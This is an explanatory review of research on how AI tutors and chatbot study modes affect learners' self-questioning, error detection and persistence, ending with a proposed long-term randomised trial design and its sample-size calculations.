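People reported about as much effort with the adjusting tutor as with the questioning tutor, and less frustration. The adjusting tutor also wrote more code per session than the tutor that answered requests (25 lines compared with 15), but it wrote the code in pieces, as the learner made each decision or repeatedly failed to. So a tutor can do much of the work and still leave most of the judgement to the learner.

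Help became less effective when the tutor repeated it. Learners resolved the difficulty after 37% of the tutor's first questions but only 22% of its third attempts. This fits Ahtisham and colleagues' finding that students who stay stuck become harder to help.

Hou and colleagues didn't test what people had learned. They also analysed only those who completed all three exercises, which left out 31 of the 162 people who started. Because this excludes anyone who gave up altogether, the experiment provides little evidence about persistence.

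### Making people stop and question

Designers can also add steps that make people think before they accept an AI's advice, a technique researchers call cognitive forcing. For example, users might have to give their own answer first, or ask for the advice instead of seeing it automatically. Wu and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which such steps reduced overreliance on AI. Fan and colleagues propose building similar steps into coursework, an approach they call "metacognitive onloading."

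Answering before seeing the AI's advice may not be enough, however. All the students in Ren's study first answered alone, but those who then consulted ChatGPT still often ended up with its wrong answers unless they also had to reflect in writing. People may need to compare the advice with their own reasoning, which they can skip even after giving an answer.

Teachers could instead try to build students' habit of questioning AI answers. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop in a French middle school. Pupils learned how chatbots produce text and why they make mistakes, then practised judging answers and improving prompts. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

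Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 52% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 67% for pupils who hadn't. After accepting one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their own final answers scored slightly higher, averaging 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

The workshop may have made pupils more willing to reject prompts without making them much better at recognising bad ones. They also accepted slightly fewer good prompts, and the difference in d′, which measures how well they told good prompts from bad, could be due to chance. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable, and 27 workshop pupils missed the test, so the pupils tested in each group may have differed from the start.

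Questionnaires would have missed much of this, because pupils' ratings of their own metacognition were almost unrelated to their scores (a correlation of 0.04). Lessons don't always work. Clerc and colleagues cite a study by Puppart and Aru in which a short course didn't reduce students' reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

### Study modes in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

The big AI companies have built some of these ideas into their chatbots. ChatGPT's Study Mode asks questions and gives hints instead of the full answer, and Gemini's Guided Learning explains a concept gradually and checks that the user is following (*Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education*, 2025). Claude's Learning Mode also relies on guiding questions, according to Maier and colleagues. All three resemble the tutor that avoided the exam losses in Bastani and colleagues' trial, but they lack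 its teacher-written hints.

When Study Mode launched, it was the ordinary model with extra instructions, and The Decoder warned that this could give inconsistent results. OpenAI said in *Introducing study mode* that it planned to train the behaviour into its main models later.

OpenAI has since run its own trial, and its *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* reports that students with access to Study Mode scored about 15% higher on a microeconomics exam than students without AI. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* notes that students showed no such gain in neuroscience. The comparison with students without AI also doesn't show whether Study Mode is better than ordinary ChatGPT.

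Contractor and Reyes describe a trial in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone, run by the team behind LearnLM, Google's model for teaching. For eight weeks, some classes used Guided Learning in half of their lessons, while the rest had ordinary lessons. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a British trial in which LearnLM prompted pupils to find their own mistakes while human tutors supervised. Pupils using Gemini at home do not have that supervision.

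Independent evidence is scarce. Kao and colleagues' trial of Study Mode in Taiwan was small and covered only one of the three products.

### When people just want the answer

Users can turn off a study mode or open another chatbot. Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, gave 885 programming students an assistant with a "See Solution" button that removed its restrictions. Half of them pressed it for at least one of three problems, and 14% for all three. Their reasons included time pressure, poor self-regulation and curiosity. The other half never pressed it, so a good default may still help many people.

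*A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes a similar experience with a question-asking chatbot in a university course of about 15 students. The instructor calls the chatbot excellent for students who were willing to engage but useless for those who wanted answers, since they could open an unrestricted model in another browser tab. The course now ends with a one-to-one conversation in which each student has to explain their own work to the instructor.

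*AIED's Unfinished Mission* (2026) argues that software can't reliably detect when students get answers elsewhere, because a determined student can retype a chatbot's solution at a believable pace. The paper recommends motivating students to do the work, for example by letting them help choose tasks that interest them.

Withholding answers can also discourage the people who most need help. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which pupils whose tutor only asked questions went from doing the minimum to refusing to take part. They quote a learner who wanted the answer because "my brain couldn't get the grasp of it". In their own experiment, they detected distress in 16% of sessions with the questioning tutor, 8% with the adjusting tutor and 1% with the tutor that answered requests.

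Cognitive load theory would predict this kind of trouble for beginners. The adjusting tutor responds by working through a similar problem and eventually gives the answer. But learners can abuse any such option by saying they are giving up when they only want the answer.

### Do the benefits outlast the design?

Feedback and reminders may work only while people see them. Maier and colleagues tested people without the AI or the feedback, so any benefit to their fraction skills lasted at least a few minutes. But they never gave people the AI again without the feedback. If they had, people might have gone straight back to asking it for answers. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* calls it an open question whether good habits last when learners move from a carefully designed tutor to ordinary AI.

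| Design | When researchers tested people | Was AI available in the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Help at a price (Wu and colleagues) | Straight after practice | No |
| Feedback and points (Maier and colleagues) | Straight after practice | No |
| Early or late access (Zhi and colleagues) | Straight after the essay | No |
| Timed access (Rotter and colleagues) | After a short drawing activity | No |
| Adjusting tutor (Hou and colleagues) | No separate test | – |
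| Workshop on questioning AI (Clerc and colleagues) | Two days later | Yes |

Oreopoulos and colleagues gave a delayed test to pupils who had used an AI tutor. The test measured their mathematics but not whether they checked their work or kept going after a mistake.

Clerc and colleagues' workshop provides the best evidence of a change in questioning that outlasts the teaching. Two days later, without reminders, the pupils who attended still questioned the chatbot more than their schoolmates did. However, they may not have become more likely to question their own answers when working without the chatbot.

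## What study could show a lasting effect?

In July 2026 Sam Illingworth, a professor who writes the newsletter *Slow AI*, argued that AI changes how people think and that they can't see this happening. Tina Austin, a UCLA researcher who studies AI and metacognition, objected that the evidence couldn't show this. In *AI Changes the Learner. But Do We Know How?* (2026), they set out their disagreement and accepted that no study had yet shown a durable change in a learner's judgement.

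Illingworth had relied on interviews with 22 professionals in healthcare and the military, which suggested that the more often a machine is right, the less people argue with it. Austin thought the interviews offered useful hypotheses, but pointed out that the researchers had no control group and took no measurements over time. Austin also doubted one of Illingworth's remedies, asking the AI to argue against its user, because a student can watch the AI supply the answer, the objection and the rebuttal without thinking. Illingworth and Austin agreed that people should form their own judgement before they see the AI's.

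Austin's criticism applies to most of the research on self-questioning, error detection and persistence. A better study would have to follow people for months and then watch what they do without AI.

### Four explanations for doing worse

If students who used AI for a term catch fewer mistakes on an unaided test than students who didn't, their habits may have changed permanently. It's also possible that they practised the material less, were unsettled by suddenly losing a tool, or were less careful from the start.

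| Explanation | Comparison that tests it | Result if this is the whole explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Less practice | Teach everyone a new topic without AI, then test them on it | No gap on the new topic |
| The jolt of losing the tool | Test straight away and again weeks later | The gap disappears by the later test |
| Different people chose AI | Assign people to kinds of AI use at random | No gap between the assigned groups |
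| A lasting change in habits | Make all three comparisons together | A gap between assigned groups on new topics, weeks later |

Differences between people are the easiest thing to mistake for an effect of AI. In a University of Tartu study of 231 students, frequent users of AI had lower results (Research in Estonia, *Frequent use of artificial intelligence may hinder students' academic performance*, 2025), but struggling students may have turned to AI more. In Wu and colleagues' puzzle experiment, people who had asked for help went on to place 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't. That gap includes any difference in skill that existed before help was available.

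To account for practice, researchers also have to decide what AI users would otherwise have been doing. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, designs a trial of AI fact-checking with two comparison groups, one that checks claims without AI and one that spends the same time on something unrelated. In a made-up example, people who practised with AI and people who practised alone both later judge 70% of new claims correctly, while people who didn't practise judge 60% correctly. Researchers need both comparison groups to see that the AI users learned something and that they learned as much as people who practised alone.

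A drop in accuracy when people lose access to the AI doesn't show a loss of skill either. In a study Trattner helped run, people judged four claims with an AI that was always right and then four without it. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% in one group and from 92.1% to 64.3% in another. Most of the drop could come from no longer having the right answer on the screen. Tiredness could also have contributed, because the unaided claims always came last. Trattner recommends randomising which claims come with help.

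### A model trial

A university could run a suitable trial in an introductory programming course. It would randomly assign students to either an assistant that writes full solutions on request or one that offers hints only after they have tried the exercise. This tests kinds of use that students might adopt, and it doesn't require finding hundreds of people willing to avoid AI. But if both assistants did equal harm, the groups would look the same. A third group working without AI would reveal this, if the university could recruit enough volunteers before assigning anyone to a group.

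| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the course | Supervised baseline tests without AI |
| Weeks 1 to 16 | Students work with their assigned assistant, and software logs their use |
| Week 17 | Unaided tests |
| Weeks 18 to 25 | A break, with as little AI use as possible |
| Week 26 | Unaided tests with new tasks |

The baseline tests need supervision. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) describes a trial at a North American university that gave programming students one of four kinds of instruction about using AI. Students took the last test on paper, without AI, about six weeks after the instruction. But they took the earlier tests at home, where they could use chatbots, so comparing those scores with the last ones wouldn't show how their unaided ability had changed.

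The software should record what students ask, whether they try the exercise first and how long they work. It should also record study done without the assistant. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, a randomised trial with 2,379 American undergraduates, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and activity on the course website by 0.90. The tutor may have displaced other useful work, which couldn't be seen from its chat logs.

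The break from AI is the hardest part to enforce, because students can open another chatbot at any time. Scheduling the break over a long holiday would help. If both groups go back to using ordinary AI instead, the final test shows whether the earlier difference between them lasts through normal AI use, but not whether it would last through two months without AI.

### What to test without AI

At both unaided sessions, everyone would first get the same short lesson on an unfamiliar topic, such as a small invented programming language. This would reduce the advantage of practising more during the term but not eliminate it, because students who know more programming will also learn the new language faster. Researchers could therefore include some tasks unrelated to programming, such as judging an argument.

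To measure error detection, the researchers would plant mistakes in some programs and leave others correct, so that they could distinguish skill at spotting errors from a greater willingness to flag them. Students should also get time to review their own answers, and the researchers could count how many mistakes each student finds.

To measure calibration, researchers would ask students for the probability that each answer is right. Trattner warns that a slider from "guessing" to "certain" doesn't produce probabilities. Researchers can score these estimates with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A student who gets 7 of 10 right and says 70% each time scores 0.21; saying 90% each time would raise the score to 0.25. But a student who gets 9 right and says 90% each time scores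 0.09, mostly by knowing more. Researchers should therefore also report calibration and accuracy separately.

Measuring persistence requires problems that are hard but within reach, which the researchers could choose for each student using the baseline results. Students could leave a problem whenever they liked but would earn money for solving it. The researchers would measure how long students keep working after a first wrong answer, whether they try a different approach and whether they return to the problem later.

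With four abilities, two test dates and three pairs of groups, there would be 24 comparisons, and about one would look significant by chance even if AI had no effect. The researchers should name their main comparison before they start. They should also state the largest difference they would treat as none, since a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two groups are equal. In Trattner's study, for example, the odds of being right eight days after practising were 0.79 times as high for people who had judged the evidence before seeing the AI's answer as for people who had seen the answer first. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.62 to 1.00, so judging first may have made people less accurate or made no difference.

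### Why questionnaires aren't enough

Choudhuri and colleagues looked for persistent effects of AI by asking students in a questionnaire how much they reflect. This takes far less work than all these tests, but if AI changes how people judge themselves, it also changes how they fill in the questionnaire.

A student might check eight of every ten answers in September and four by January. If their classmates have also started checking less, the student may still rate their own carefulness 4 out of 5 on both questionnaires. The ratings could also show a decline that didn't happen, because a student who has read that chatbots make people lazy may start to notice lapses they always had. Random assignment doesn't solve this, since the two kinds of assistant could give students different ideas of what careful work is.

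Researchers could still use questionnaires to compare each student's self-rating with the number of answers the student reopened, and see whether the two become less closely related during the term. The ratings shouldn't be the main result, because Clerc and colleagues found almost no relation between pupils' ratings of their own metacognition and their scores.

Chat logs don't capture the planning students do outside the chat. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes software that tracks persistence and metacognition partly by grading students' conversations with ChatGPT. If a student learned to plan an essay on paper before opening ChatGPT, the log would contain less evidence of planning even though their planning had improved.

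### How many people it needs

Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. Suppose they want to detect a d of 0.2, which would put the average person in one group ahead of about 58% of the other. For two equal groups and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of people needed in each is:

n = 2(1.960 + 0.842)² / d²

A study comparing two equal groups needs about n = 2(1.960 + 0.842)²/d² people in each group, where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.960 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.842 from 80% power. If d is 0.2, each group needs 393 people. If d is 0.1, each needs about 1,570. Barcaui tested about 43 students per group after 45 days, which gives 80% power only if the true effect was about 0.6 or more.

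To still have 393 people per group after 30% drop out, the researchers have to recruit 562 per group (393 / 0.7). The people who leave may be those who give up most easily, and more of them may leave one group than the other. Recruiting extra people doesn't fix this, so the researchers should try hard to test everyone they assigned to a group, including students who stopped using the assistant.

Good baseline tests reduce the number of participants a study needs. If baseline scores correlate at 0.7 with final scores, adjusting for them removes about half of the unexplained variation, and about 200 people per group would be enough before allowing for dropout. The correlation over half a year may be lower for behaviour such as giving up.

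Students in the same class share tips and passwords, so researchers may prefer to assign whole classes rather than individual students. Classmates also share a teacher, which makes their results alike, so each extra classmate adds less information than a student from a new class. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity as the share of variation in scores that lies between classes. If it is 0.1 and classes have 25 students, the trial needs 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4 times as many students as it would with individual assignment. That is 1,337 students per group, or 54 classes. With 30% dropout in every class, it needs 60 classes per group.

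The number of classes therefore matters more than the number of students. Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 students, but they had only 30 instructors, an average of 79 students per instructor. If students with the same instructor were as similar as in this example, they would provide about as much information as 270 students assigned individually. The researchers compared sections of the same course, which removes some of that similarity.

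### Encouragement and staggered roll-outs

Researchers who can't control how people use AI can randomly encourage some of them to use it differently, for example with free accounts, reminders or a lesson. They then compare everyone they encouraged with everyone they didn't, regardless of how each person actually used AI. This is called an intention-to-treat comparison. OpenAI analysed its trial of Study Mode this way because some students used it more than others.

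Suppose 70% of encouraged students rely on AI for answers, compared with 40% of the others, and the encouraged group scores 3 points lower on average. If encouragement affected scores only by changing AI use, the students whose AI use it changed lost an average of 3 / 0.3 = 10 points. But encouragement could easily affect scores in other ways. A lesson about using AI carefully might also teach students to check their own work, and Wu and colleagues' charge for each request might have made people think harder even when they didn't make one.

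These designs also need many more people. When encouragement changes the behaviour of only 30% of people, an effect of 0.2 on each of them becomes an average of 0.06 across everyone encouraged, which takes about 11 times as many people to detect.

In a staggered roll-out, all schools eventually get the AI, but they start at different times. If a lottery decides the order, researchers can compare early schools with those still waiting. This is fairer than permanently refusing some pupils the AI, but the comparison ends once the last schools start. A one-year gap between the first and last schools could show the effects of one year of use, but not five. Since the early schools would still be using the AI, researchers would also have to take it away for a while to see whether any effect lasts.

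Estonia's AI Leap, a national programme that gives students a version of ChatGPT built to ask questions, shows why governments may not choose this study design. According to a case study by Apolitical, a network for public servants, the first stage covered all 154 upper secondary schools so that every student had the same access. *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*, from the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research, describes a plan to start with grades 10 and 11 and add vocational schools and new 10th graders a year later. But vocational students differ from other students in many ways, so comparing the stages can't isolate the effect of AI.

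### Practical and ethical obstacles

People who don't use AI are increasingly hard to find. Apolitical reports that between 64% and 90% of Estonian students already used tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork. By March 2026, about two months after a new app became available, 7,700 of roughly 20,000 students had activated it. A trial comparing students with and without access to the app would mostly compare one mixture of AI tools with another.

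The AI also changes during a long trial. Contractor and Reyes gave their students GPT-4o, but much stronger models were available by the October 2026 version of their paper. Researchers could keep one model throughout, but students might abandon it for a better one. If researchers update the model instead, random assignment still makes the comparison fair as long as both groups get each update at the same time, but the result is an average over several models. Trattner advises recording model versions, prompts and answers so that others can at least find out what people used.

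Ethical objections apply to both giving AI and withholding it. A researcher who suspects that ready-made answers weaken students' habits has to justify giving such answers to hundreds of students for a term. One defence is that many students already use AI this way, but the trial should still stop early if one group falls far behind. Trattner adds that researchers shouldn't take help away during real, high-stakes decisions. A hospital study could use simulated patients instead.

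People without AI may also feel left out. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), 62% of the control group wanted to try the assistant when researchers offered it after the experiment. A long trial could make the same offer, but only after the final test, because earlier access would end the comparison between people with and without AI.

### Trials under way

The largest relevant trial is in Estonia, where the University of Tartu, Stanford University and OpenAI are studying nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 over several months. They combine chat logs with standardised tests, and track persistence and self-regulation as well as learning. Apolitical reported that findings were due in 2026. The trial is large enough and includes some of the right measures, but how much it can show about lasting effects depends on whether the researchers also test students'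 habits without the app, weeks after they stop using it. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result, so other researchers will need access to the data.

In England, the Education Endowment Foundation announced three randomised trials for spring and summer 2027 (*EEF launches three landmark studies to investigate how AI affects how…*).

| Trial | Schools (up to) | Comparison | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
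| Mathematics homework, ages 13–14 | 51 | Gemini's Guided Learning for six weeks, or usual support | In class |
| Science revision, ages 14–15 | 63 | Guided AI, standard AI or none | Unaided, one to two weeks later |
| Biology, ages 13–14 | 20 | With or without AI tools | About three weeks later |

The biology trial comes closest to measuring metacognition, because it will also examine how well pupils judge when to hand a task to AI. But none of the three combines months of use with a delayed test of pupils' habits. Austin is also helping to lead longitudinal studies in the United States and elsewhere, which haven't reported results.

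A school that wants pupils to be able to check their own work needs to know whether a term with a chatbot makes them worse at it. A trial could measure that, but it can't determine which skills pupils should keep. Some researchers doubt that more trials are what schools need most. Leaton Gray (2026), in *AI is exposing the limits of education's 'what works' obsession*, argues that England has become very good at testing educational interventions but may now be answering the wrong questions about AI. On this view, better evidence about an intervention doesn't by itself overcome educational disadvantage.
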